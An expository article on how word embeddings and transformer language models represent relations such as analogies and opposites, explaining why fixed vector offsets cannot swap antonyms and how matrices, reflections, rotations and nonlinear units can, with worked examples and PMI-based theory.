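# Word relations as linear maps: analogies and opposites in word embeddings and transformers

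## Words as vectors and relations as functions

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word in a computer model of language. Training places words with similar uses near one another. In 2013 it became widely known that arithmetic on embeddings can also answer analogy questions. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is *queen*. The same difference seems to separate *woman* from *man* and *queen* from *king*, so applying a relation to a word looks like adding a fixed vector.

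Adding a fixed vector to a word's embedding cannot represent opposites in both directions. If adding the vector to *hot* gives *cold*, adding it again to *cold* moves farther from *hot* instead of back to it. Yet language models readily give the opposite of either word. Explaining how they do this requires distinguishing several meanings of "linear" and examining the operations a model can perform.

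### The parallelogram rule

The vectors in the *king* example are static embeddings, which means each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways to train them, which became known as word2vec. The skip-gram method trains a simple classifier to predict, from each word in a text, the words up to ten places away, with more weight on the nearer ones. The continuous bag-of-words method predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. Neither method gives the model any information about gender, capital cities or other relations beyond what the text contains.

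Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (2, 3) and *king* at (5, 2). The step from *man* to *woman* is (2, 3) − (1, 1) = (1, 2), and adding it to *king* gives (6, 4). If *queen* lies there, the four words form a parallelogram, and the step from *man* to *king*, (4, 1), is also the step from *woman* to *queen*. For the question "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the rule computes the vector **c** + **b** − **a**. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the result almost never matches a word's vector exactly. Mikolov and colleagues therefore excluded the three words in the question and chose the remaining word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result.

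The rule is forty years older than word2vec and began as a theory of human reasoning. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how much the animals differ. They asked 35 students to rank four answers to problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" About 71% of the first choices went to the animal closest to the point **c** + **b** − **a**, and under 5% to the most distant one. This supports the rule for relations that amount to differences in qualities such as size, but the experiment did not test opposites, because mammals have none.

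The word2vec test set has a category named "Opposite". Mikolov and colleagues give two example pairs, *possibly*/*impossibly* and *ethical*/*unethical*. In both, the second word is the first with a negative prefix, and adding a fixed vector could in principle capture that change. A good score on this category would not show that adding a fixed vector could take *hot* to *cold* and also *cold* to *hot*.

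### Relations as functions

A relation function maps a word, called the subject, to a word related to it, called the object. For example, the capital-city function maps *France* to *Paris*. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) express this with vectors in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. A function R represents a relation if R(**s**) ≈ **o** whenever the relation holds between a subject with vector **s** and an object with vector **o**.

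An involution is a function that returns the original input when applied twice. A cyclic relation returns to its start after a fixed number of steps, such as seven for "next day of the week" or two for an involution. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats opposites as a cyclic task and proves that no fixed offset can carry out any cyclic task.

Taking the opposite is only roughly an involution, because doing it twice does not always return the original word. Todd and colleagues built their antonym data from word lists that gave both *difficult* and *complex* as opposites of *simple*, and they had to choose one answer per word. If *difficult* and *complex* both map to *simple*, then *simple* can map back to only one of them.

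It also matters which words a function accepts as input. "Female counterpart" takes *man* to *woman* and *king* to *queen*, but it isn't applied to *woman*. "Counterpart of the other sex" takes *man* to *woman* and *woman* to *man*, so it is an involution, and a fixed step fails on it as it does on *hot* and *cold*. This difference doesn't show in analogy questions because the order of the example pair sets the direction. *Man* followed by *woman* gives the step (1, 2), and the reverse order gives (−1, −2). A request to a language model for "the opposite of *cold*" includes no such direction, so the model has to work it out from the word itself.

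### Three meanings of "linear"

Researchers call all of the following linear:

- An offset, also called a translation, adds the same vector to every subject: **x** becomes **x** + **v**.
- A linear map multiplies the subject by a fixed matrix, so **x** becomes A**x**. An affine map then adds an offset, which gives A**x** + **b**.
- Information is linearly readable if a linear classifier can recover it from the vector, that is, if some weighted sum of the coordinates falls above a threshold when a property holds and below it when the property does not.

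Adding a fixed nonzero offset to a vector is an affine map whose matrix is the identity. It is not strictly a linear map, because a linear map leaves the zero vector where it is. A general matrix can stretch the space, rotate it or swap two coordinates, which an offset cannot do.

Reading a property from a word's vector is a different operation from changing that property by adding an offset, as the four words above show. With coordinates *x* and *y*, the sum −*x* + 4*y* equals 3 for *man* and *king* and 10 for *woman* and *queen*, so gender is linearly readable with the weights (−1, 4). The offset that changes gender is (1, 2), which points in a different direction. The offset and the weights also change differently when the coordinates are rescaled. If every first coordinate doubles, the offset becomes (2, 2), but the weights must become (−½, 4) to give the same readings. *The Linear Representation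 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that, for vectors of any length, an offset and a set of classifier weights are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as the same sort of list. Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

Whether a linear classifier can read a property from a vector also depends on how the property is described. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing the discs of the player about to move from those of the other player. The players take turns, so translating "mine" into "black" means reversing the answer on every second move, which a single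 weighted sum cannot do. Opposites pose a similar problem, because the right direction there also depends on the input. The survey adds that even a perfect classifier shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, one has to change the vector and check how the output changes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. The phrase goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

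The hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a formal version in which each concept has its own vector and the model's internal vector is their sum, **h** = **c**₁ + **c**₂ + … + **c**ₙ. If two inputs differ in a single concept, such as male versus female, their vectors differ by the offset **c**(female) − **c**(male), whatever else the sum contains. Concepts can also be read out linearly if their vectors are close to perpendicular. The hypothesis implies nothing about relation functions, however. Suppose *hot* is the sum of a vector for temperature and one for "high", and *cold* is the sum of the same temperature vector and one for "low". Both words fit the hypothesis, but the step from *hot* to *cold* is still the exact reverse of the step from *cold* to *hot*, so the model still needs a way to choose between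 the two steps.

Researchers disagree about what the hypothesis requires. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team acknowledged that the 2022 definition had combined two claims: that every feature is a single direction, and that features add and scale as vectors do. The team cares mainly about the second claim, which allows for features that occupy a plane, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Lee and colleagues also object that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, already has counterexamples, while the weak version, that some are, can hardly be false. They propose that any claim that features are linear should name the model, layer, feature and data. This is sensible, and claims that a relation is linear should meet the same standard.

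### What a transformer computes

A static embedding gives *hot* the same vector in "hot soup" and "hot topic". A transformer, the design behind current language models, begins with a similar table and then revises the vectors in the light of the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Todd and colleagues write one layer's contribution as

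**h**ₗ = **h**ₗ₋₁ + **m**ₗ + Σⱼ **a**ₗⱼ

where **h**ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, **m**ₗ is the output of that layer's feed-forward part and each **a**ₗⱼ is the output of one attention head. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters on which both Todd's and Hernandez's groups ran experiments, has 28 layers with 16 heads in each.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. To determine which tokens to read, a head computes a score for each pair of tokens from their hidden states. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one using the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The head also multiplies the hidden state of every token it reads by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream of the current token. In the prompt "The opposite of hot is", a head at the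 last token might put nearly all its weight on *hot*. It then adds approximately the OV matrix times the hidden state of *hot*, which is a linear map applied to the subject. A head often works internally with only 64 or 128 dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. One head can therefore carry over only a small part of what a hidden state contains.

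The feed-forward layers process each token separately. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiply by a second matrix and add the result to the residual stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives the example of Michael Jordan's name. Units in the middle of the layer respond to "Michael", to "Jordan" and to the two together, and the second matrix turns the active units into a vector for "plays basketball". The nonlinear function lets a layer add different vectors for different inputs, and without it the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. In principle, one unit could respond only to *hot* and add the vector from *hot* to *cold*, while another responds only to *cold* and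 adds the reverse vector.

Before each attention or feed-forward step, most transformers also normalise the hidden state. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scaling and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the vector. As a result, making a hidden state longer does not make the output proportionally larger, which Hernandez and colleagues had to correct for when they fitted affine maps to a model. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

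| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Adding outputs to the residual stream | Yes |
| Computing the attention weights | No |
| Applying the OV matrix, with the attention weights held fixed | Yes |
| The two matrices of a feed-forward layer | Yes, or affine where the layer adds constants |
| The function between those matrices | No |
| Normalisation | No, because of the division |
| Output scores from the normalised final state | Yes |
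| Probabilities from the scores | No, though the ranking of tokens stays the same |

A transformer thus has both linear and nonlinear ways of getting from a subject to its object, and several kinds of evidence help show which it uses. Mathematical proofs can establish which relation functions an offset, a matrix or an affine map could compute in any model. Statistical theories try to explain why ordinary text should produce parallel offsets between related words, and tests on stored vectors measure how parallel those offsets are in practice and how opposites compare with other relations. Researchers also fit affine maps to a working model's hidden states to measure how much of its computation a single map can reproduce. They study small transformers, built by hand or trained on one relation, to learn which mechanisms would be sufficient. To test whether a large model depends on such a mechanism,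 they alter a hidden state and observe the output, and they inspect the weights to find the heads and layers that turn *hot* into *cold*.

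## What offsets, matrices and affine maps can and cannot do

A proof can rule out an operation for every model, or show that it would work if word vectors were arranged in a certain way. Only measurement can show whether a trained model arranges its vectors that way or uses that operation.

### Offsets

Todd and colleagues need only two equations to rule out an offset for opposites. Let **w** be the vector for *big* and **w**′ the vector for *small*, and suppose that adding **v** turns each into the other:

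**w** + **v** = **w**′

**w**′ + **v** = **w**

Adding the equations and cancelling **w** + **w**′ from both sides leaves 2**v** = 0, so the offset is zero and the two words would have the same vector. Longer cycles fail in the same way. If **v** leads from each day of the week to the next, the seven equations add up to 7**v** = 0, and a cycle of *n* steps gives *n***v** = 0.

In practice an offset only has to land near the right word, but this doesn't help with opposites. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) allows for an error in each direction. If **w** + **v** misses **w**′ by **ε**₁ and **w**′ + **v** misses **w** by **ε**₂, then 2**v** = **ε**₁ + **ε**₂, so small errors force a small offset. Choosing the nearest word doesn't help either. For *big* to end up nearer to *small* than to where it started, **v** has to carry it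 more than halfway to *small*. **v** also has to carry *small* more than halfway to *big*, and no vector can do both because the directions are opposite. The same holds for angles, which word2vec tests use instead of distances.

Some tests hide this failure. The word2vec tests exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so an offset of zero gives the right answer in both directions whenever *big* and *small* are each other's nearest neighbours.

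The order of the words within each pair can also hide the fact that one offset cannot map both *hot* to *cold* and *cold* to *hot*. The offsets for these two directions sum to zero, so the average over a list that contains every pair in both orders is exactly zero. If the list always runs from the high end of a scale to the low end, the average may be a long vector that points towards "low", and adding it may work well on that list. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) tested average offsets on the "Opposite" pairs from the word2vec test set, which run from a word to the same word with a negative prefix. The offset led to the right word in 52% of cases, but this does not measure how well an offset works in the reverse direction.

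In *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020) tested offsets on words from both sides of each pair, using word2vec vectors. When they added the offset to words of one sex and subtracted it from words of the other, they found the right partner for 62.5% of the words. When they added it to every word, the score fell to 25%. For capitals and countries, the scores were 64% and 32%. The offset was about two to two and a half times as accurate when they used each word's side of the pair to decide whether to add or subtract it.

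### Matrices and reflections

A matrix can swap a word with its antonym, even though Todd and colleagues describe the antonym task as nonlinear. Their proof excludes only offsets. Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector is 1 at the high end of a scale and −1 at the low end, while the second coordinate identifies the scale. Then *hot* is (1, 1), *cold* is (−1, 1), *tall* is (1, 2) and *short* is (−1, 2). The matrix diag(−1, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and leaves the second alone. It swaps *hot* with *cold* and *tall* with *short*, and applying it twice returns each vector to its original value. This matrix is a reflection, and every reflection that leaves the origin in place is a linear involution, meaning a linear map that is its own inverse.

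Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, proposed much the same arrangement for the word *not*. They divided a word's vector into a part for its domain, such as colour, and a part for its value within that domain, such as blue. Their matrix for *not* keeps the domain and multiplies the value by −μ, with μ between 0 and 1. Setting μ to 1 would make the matrix an exact involution, but μ is smaller because *not bad* is weaker praise than *good*. If *bad* has the value −1 and μ is ½, then *not bad* has the value ½ and *not not bad* has the value −¼, which is milder than *bad*.

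A network may be unable to use a suitable matrix even if one exists. Hermann and colleagues simplified a design in which every word has a vector and a matrix, making the matrix of a phrase the sum of its words' matrices. To invert values, *not* needs the matrix above. But *not blue* should also combine with other words just as *blue* does, which requires the matrix of *not* to be zero.

It is possible to state exactly when one affine map can swap a whole list of pairs. Suppose f(**x**) = A**x** + **b** takes **w** to **w**′ and **w**′ to **w**. Subtracting one equation from the other removes **b** and gives

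A(**w** − **w**′) = −(**w** − **w**′)

so the matrix reverses the difference between the two words. Averaging the equations gives f(**m**) = **m**, where **m** is the midpoint between them. These two conditions are also sufficient. Each word lies half the difference away from the midpoint, on opposite sides, so a map that keeps the midpoint and reverses the difference exchanges the words.

To swap every pair in a list, an affine map must reverse each pair difference and keep each midpoint in place, so its matrix A must leave the difference between any two midpoints unchanged. Only the zero vector can be both reversed and unchanged. One affine map can therefore swap all the pairs if and only if no nonzero vector is both a weighted sum of pair differences and a weighted sum of differences between midpoints. The pairs *hot*/*cold* and *tall*/*short* meet this condition because the words in each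 pair differ only in the first coordinate and the midpoints, (0, 1) and (0, 2), differ only in the second.

No single affine map on a line can swap −1 with 1 and also swap 1.5 with 2.5. The first swap requires *x* → −*x*, and the second requires *x* → 4 − *x*. Adding a second dimension makes both swaps possible if it separates the pairs. With −1 and 1 at height 0, and 1.5 and 2.5 at height 1, the linear map (*x*, *y*) → (−*x* + 4*y*, *y*) swaps both pairs, because the 4*y* term adds 0 to the first pair and 4 to the second. This map is an oblique reflection, in which points cross the mirror at a slant.

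Cycles longer than two steps call for rotations. If the days of the week are equally spaced in order around the unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), a rotation by one seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, takes each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. It maps (*x*, *y*) to approximately (0.62*x* − 0.78*y*, 0.78*x* + 0.62*y*), and seven applications return every day to itself. Like the swap, the rotation leaves the average of the points unchanged, as any affine map that permutes them must.

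Ishibashi and colleagues tried to turn a word into its counterpart by reflecting its word2vec or GloVe vector in a learned mirror. They trained a mirror for each relation, using 1,354 pairs for antonyms, and tested the antonym mirror on 290 more pairs. A single mirror gave the right antonym for none of the test words. For gender, its accuracy was 21% with word2vec and 12.5% with GloVe. A single mirror is much more restricted than affine maps in general, because it has to pass through the midpoint of every pair and all the pair differences have to be parallel. The antonym result is therefore evidence against one shared scale of opposition in these vectors, but it doesn't rule out an affine map that reverses many directions at once.

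When Ishibashi and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a different mirror to each word, antonym accuracy rose to 29% with word2vec and 34% with GloVe. The resulting map is no longer affine, and it need not be an involution, since *hot* and *cold* may get different mirrors. A neural network that predicted the opposite's vector directly scored slightly higher, at 36% and 37%, but it changed about 98% of the words it should have left alone, while the method with a mirror for each word changed none of them.

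### Offsets and rotations in knowledge graphs

Researchers ran into the same limits when they trained vectors specifically to represent relations. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Paris*, *capital of*, *France*. In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. TransE learns a vector for each entity and an offset for each relation. Training moves the subject's vector plus the offset close to the object's vector for true facts, and away from it for false facts made by replacing the subject or object at random. Bordes and colleagues chose offsets mainly because knowledge graphs contain many hierarchies, where the same offset can lead from every parent to its children.

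A symmetric relation holds in both directions whenever it holds in one, so TransE can represent it exactly only with an offset of zero. Related entities then have the same vector, and every symmetric relation has the same offset. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaces the offset with a set of rotations. Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, or a point in a plane, and a relation turns each of these points by a fixed angle. Applying a symmetric relation twice must return each point to its start, so each angle has to be zero or half a turn. A half turn multiplies a coordinate by −1, so the relation's matrix has only 1 and −1 on its diagonal, like the one that swaps *hot* and *cold*. Angles of one seventh of a turn would represent "next day of the week".

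RotatE learned this pattern without any instruction that a relation was symmetric. Sun and colleagues trained it on facts from WordNet, a database of relations between word senses. The learned angles for "similar to" were all zero or half a turn, while those for "is a kind of", which holds in only one direction, showed no such pattern.

Sun and colleagues also compared how well RotatE and TransE predict missing facts. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct answer ranked first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. On a version of the WordNet data in which symmetric relations are common, RotatE scored 0.476 and TransE scored 0.226. On facts from Freebase, a database of general knowledge, part of RotatE's lead came from a better training method. RotatE scored 0.797 on these facts, and the training method raised TransE's score from 0.463 in earlier work to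 0.735. On the WordNet data, the same method raised a 50-dimensional version of TransE from 0.186 to 0.223, still less than half of RotatE's score. That fits the explanation that offsets cannot represent symmetric relations, though the data contain other relations too.

A model that can represent a relation may still fail to learn it. Bordes and colleagues compared TransE with an older method that gives each relation two matrices. They showed that the older method can do everything TransE can if its vectors have one extra coordinate that always equals 1, since a matrix can then reproduce any affine map. Yet TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten for 89% of WordNet test facts, compared with 81% for the older method. The older method also did worse than TransE on the Freebase facts it was trained on, so it had failed to fit its training data.

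### Memorisation and many-to-many opposites

Matrices can also fit too much. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and a 300-dimensional space can hold at most 300 such vectors. For any linearly independent word vectors and any choice of targets, some matrix maps every word exactly to its target, and those targets determine where it maps weighted sums of the words. In 300 dimensions, one matrix could therefore swap the words in 150 pairs of opposites, and another could do the same for 150 random pairs, such as *hot* and *Tuesday*.

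A perfect fit to the pairs used to determine the matrix is thus no evidence that a relation is linear. The matrix must also be tested on held-out words. Such testing matters even more for transformers, whose hidden states may have thousands of dimensions, more than the number of words in many word lists.

Ethayarajh avoided this problem by computing the average offset of the word pairs and fitting a matrix to imitate it on 2,000 random words, rather than fitting the matrix to the pairs themselves. The best such matrix found the right word for 59% of the "Opposite" pairs, and the best one limited to rotations and reflections found it for 62%, compared with 52% for the offset itself. These matrices cannot have memorised individual pairs, but they imitate a step in one direction, and the average offset came from the same pairs used in the test. The scores therefore do not show that a matrix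 can map a word to its opposite and the opposite back to the word.

Real antonymy does not satisfy the exact conditions, because many words have several opposites, as *loud* has *quiet* and *soft*. Ali and colleagues describe a general source of such cases, which is that if *good* is the opposite of *bad*, and *evil* is a synonym of *bad*, then *good* is usually an opposite of *evil* too. If an affine map sends both *quiet* and *soft* exactly to *loud*, its linear part sends the difference between their vectors to zero. Such a map cannot be an involution, because applying it a second time could not recover both words. At best, an involution can send *quiet* and *soft* to two points near *loud*, and send *loud* to a point near one or both of them. Researchers testing maps on antonyms therefore have to decide which answers to accept and how close the output must be to one of them.

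Ali and colleagues gave each word two vectors to distinguish antonyms from synonyms. Training moves the antonym vector of *hot* close to the synonym vector of *cold*, and the antonym vector of *cold* close to the synonym vector of *hot*. These two goals don't conflict because each word has a different position in each space.

### Copying and giving opposites in one network

A language model can have the same freedom, because the vector through which a word enters the model may differ from the vector that determines its output score. The proof against offsets uses one vector for both. Suppose that *hot* enters with the value 1 and *cold* with the value −1, but that a positive final value raises the score of *cold* and a negative one raises the score of *hot*. This model gives opposites with no offset and no reflection. To repeat a word instead, it would have to undo the reversal, which it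 cannot do by adding a vector.

No affine network can both copy words and give their opposites if an added vector selects the task. Let **w** and **w**′ be the hidden states for *hot* and *cold* at the point where the network adds the task vector, and let the rest of the network compute A**x** + **b**. Let **d** be the output vector of *hot* minus the output vector of *cold*. The score of *hot* minus the score of *cold* is then **d** · (A**x** + **b**), where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products.

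Suppose that adding the vector **c** makes the network copy. *Hot* must then outscore *cold* when the input is *hot*, and *cold* must outscore *hot* when the input is *cold*:

**d** · (A(**w** + **c**) + **b**) > 0

**d** · (A(**w**′ + **c**) + **b**) < 0

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes both **c** and **b** and leaves

**d** · A(**w** − **w**′) > 0

Now suppose that adding a different vector **o** makes the network give opposites. Both inequalities change direction, and the same subtraction leaves

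**d** · A(**w** − **w**′) < 0

The left-hand side is the same number in both cases, so no choice of **c**, **o**, A or **b** can make it positive for copying and negative for opposites.

In the coordinates used earlier, the first coordinate is 1 for *hot* and −1 for *cold*. If the score difference equals this coordinate, the network copies its input. To make *hot* produce *cold*, the added vector has to lower the first coordinate by more than 1. The same vector also lowers the coordinate of *cold* from −1 to below −2, so the network outputs *cold* for both words.

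The proof compares only two scores, so it holds even if we require only that the right token ranks first. It holds for any number of dimensions and allows different input and output vectors. A final normalisation does not change the result as long as the network adds no constants after dividing, because dividing a score difference by a positive number cannot change its sign. The result does not apply to two tasks with different output words. An affine network might repeat English words under one task vector and give French opposites under another, since the relevant **d** would differ, but it could not both translate *hot* and *cold* into French and give their French opposites.

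Nor does the proof show that giving opposites is itself nonlinear, since a single matrix can do that. The nonlinear part is the choice between the tasks, which has the same structure as the logical function exclusive-or. Write 0 for *hot* and 1 for *cold*, and 0 for "copy" and 1 for "opposite":

| Word | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *hot* (0) | copy (0) | *hot* (0) |
| *cold* (1) | copy (0) | *cold* (1) |
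| *hot* (0) | opposite (1) | *cold* (1) |
| *cold* (1) | opposite (1) | *hot* (0) |

The answer is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs, the word and the task, is 1. Changing the word from 0 to 1 must raise the output when the task is to copy and lower it when the task is to give the opposite. A weighted sum of the inputs can't do both, because the same change in the word always changes the sum by the same amount, whatever the task.

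One nonlinear unit is enough to fix this. With *s* for the word and *t* for the task, the formula *s* + *t* − 2 ReLU(*s* + *t* − 1) gives the correct answer in all four rows. The ReLU unit is active only when the word is *cold* and the task is "opposite", where it lowers the result from 2 to 0. This unit can handle all pairs of opposites if they share one coordinate for high and low, but a network may need many such units if each pair differs in its own direction.

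In a transformer, the task can change a word's effect in several places. If the attention weights were the same for every prompt, and the model had no normalisation and no nonlinear function in its feed-forward layers, then "the opposite of" and *hot* would each contribute a vector, the vectors would add, and the proof would apply. But attention weights change with the prompt. A head whose OV matrix has negative eigenvalues, and so reverses some directions, could produce the reversal, and the attention weights could switch that head on only when the task is to give an opposite.

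In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified case in which a network multiplies the task vector by the word instead of only adding the two. Given a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", they take the hidden state at the last arrow as a task vector and insert it into a new prompt without examples, such as "big →". They conjecture that the inserted vector works like a single example pair. In a transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax, an example with input **x** and output **y** gives a prediction for a new word **q** proportional to **y**(**x** · **q**). Despite its name, linear attention is not affine here, because it multiplies vectors from the prompt by one another.

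That multiplication is enough to switch tasks on a single scale. If *hot* is 1 and *cold* is −1, the example pair (1, 1) gives the prediction *q*, which copies the word, and the pair (1, −1) gives −*q*, which is its opposite. But the prediction is always a multiple of **y**, so all the answers from one example lie on one line through the origin. *Cold* at (−1, 1) and *short* at (−1, 2) do not lie on one such line, so no single example can give the correct opposites of both *hot* and *tall*. The prediction comes from a rank-one matrix, which can swap two vectors only if they are equal or exact negatives of each other.

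Dong and colleagues devised word tasks that no rank-one matrix can solve, and single task vectors failed on them in large language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts with examples improved results across a range of tasks. Their limit on single vectors depends on the conjecture that a model uses an inserted vector as it would use one example. Todd and colleagues found that a single function vector can make GPT-J and larger models produce many correct antonyms, which suggests the conjecture does not describe everything these models do with such a vector. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a function and tests this on antonyms and eight inflection tasks, such as forming plurals or past tenses. If the function adds different vectors for *hot* and *cold*, the vectors no longer cancel in the subtraction, so the copy-versus-opposite proof does not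 apply.

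## Why word statistics produce parallel offsets

Word2vec learns only which words appear near each other, so an explanation of the *king* example has to start from those co-occurrences. That explanation should also help identify which relations will not produce a shared offset.

### From counts to vectors

Before word2vec, researchers often built embeddings by counting. As Allen (2022) describes in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, they moved a window through a large body of text and recorded how often each context word appeared near each target word. The counts for a target word form a vector with one coordinate per context word. These vectors are long and contain many zeros, so many methods compressed them to fewer dimensions.

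Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is, since *the* appears often near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing a pair's frequency with chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*))] = log [*p*(*c* | *w*) / *p*(*c*)]

Here *p*(*c* | *w*) is the share of *c* among the words near *w*. PMI is zero if *c* is as common near *w* as elsewhere, positive if it is more common and negative if it is less so. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 3 means that *c* is eight times as common near *w* as elsewhere.

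Most theories of word2vec study the skip-gram method with negative sampling. For each observed pair of nearby words, this method draws *k* random pairs and trains a classifier to tell the observed pair from the random ones. Each word has one vector **w** for its role as a target and another, **c**, for its role as context, and the classifier uses only their dot product. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that, with enough dimensions, training reaches its optimum when

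**w** · **c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

for every pair. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, which means that it writes the table, shifted by a constant, as the product of a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors. The factorisation is only approximate in practice, because the table has a column for each of many thousands of words and the vectors have only a few hundred dimensions.

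### Equal ratios give equal steps

Suppose *throne* is ten times as common near *king* as near *man*, and ten times as common near *queen* as near *woman*. The following table gives invented counts per 1,000 context words, in which the *king*-to-*man* ratio equals the *queen*-to-*woman* ratio for every context word.

| Invented counts | *throne* | *beard* | *gown* | *street* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
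| *man* | 10 | 80 | 10 | 900 |
| *king* | 100 | 80 | 10 | 810 |
| *woman* | 10 | 10 | 80 | 900 |
| *queen* | 100 | 10 | 80 | 810 |

From *man* to *king*, the counts change by factors of 10, 1, 1 and 0.9, and they change by the same factors from *woman* to *queen*. The logarithm of each factor is a difference in PMI, because *p*(*c*) cancels:

PMI(*king*, *c*) − PMI(*man*, *c*) = log [*p*(*c* | *king*) / *p*(*c* | *man*)]

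With base-2 logarithms, the steps from *man* to *king* and from *woman* to *queen* are both about (3.32, 0, 0, −0.15). The steps from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are both (0, −3, 3, 0), so the four rows of PMI values form an exact parallelogram.

A linear compression of the rows to a few hundred dimensions keeps equal steps equal, because A**x** − A**y** = A(**x** − **y**). Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that a least-squares fit to the PMI table compresses the rows linearly. Word2vec's compression is nonlinear, so they have to assume that it preserves sums well enough.

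The researchers who introduced GloVe in 2014 suggested that matching ratios explain analogies. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves this for an exact factorisation whose context vectors span the whole space. In that case, one offset fits every pair in a list if and only if, for each context word, the ratio is the same for every pair. Real text can meet this condition only roughly, and the theories below differ mainly in how they account for that.

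### Paraphrases and their errors

Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same distribution of context words as the whole set has when its members occur together. For example, *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* are about the same as those around *man* and *royal* in passages that contain both. For each context word *c*,

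PMI(*king*, *c*) = PMI(*man*, *c*) + PMI(*royal*, *c*) + ρ(*c*) + σ(*c*) − τ

The equation has three error terms:

- ρ(*c*) is the paraphrase error, log [*p*(*c* | *king*) / *p*(*c* | *man*, *royal*)].
- σ(*c*) is log [*p*(*man*, *royal* | *c*) / (*p*(*man* | *c*) *p*(*royal* | *c*))], which is zero if *man* and *royal* occur independently of each other near *c*.
- τ is the same quantity without the condition on *c*, so it is zero if the two words are independent in the text as a whole.

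Allen and Hospedales next define word transformation, which allows subtraction as well as addition. They let one set of words paraphrase another, and treat subtracting a word from one side as adding it to the other. Adding *queen* and subtracting *woman* therefore transforms *man* into *king* if {*man*, *queen*} paraphrases {*king*, *woman*}. They define an analogy as two transformations that add and subtract the same words. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" is an analogy under the same condition, because adding *queen* to *woman* and subtracting *woman* trivially gives *queen*.

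So **queen** equals **king** − **man** + **woman** plus a compressed version of the error terms. The σ and τ terms come in pairs, one for {*king*, *woman*} and one for {*man*, *queen*}, and they cancel if the words in one set depend on each other about as much as the words in the other. The constant log *k* also cancels, because each set has two words. When Allen and Hospedales computed the errors for the *king* example from a text corpus, the total was smallest for *queen*.

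For each context word, the error terms add up to the logarithm of the factor by which the two ratios differ. The theory therefore splits departures from the ratio condition into interpretable parts, but it does not show that those departures are small. That depends on whether {*man*, *queen*} and {*king*, *woman*} have similar contexts in the text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a second test, based on distances. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as PMI(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*x*, *y*) and show that, under their assumptions, the squared distance between the words' vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. According to their theorem, one offset fits a list of pairs exactly when three conditions hold. The shifted PMI of the two words in a pair must be the same for every pair. For any two pairs, the shifted PMI of the two first words must equal that of the two second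 words. The PMI rows of those four words must also lie in one plane. Across 14 categories of the word2vec test set, analogies were less accurate where the shifted PMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70.

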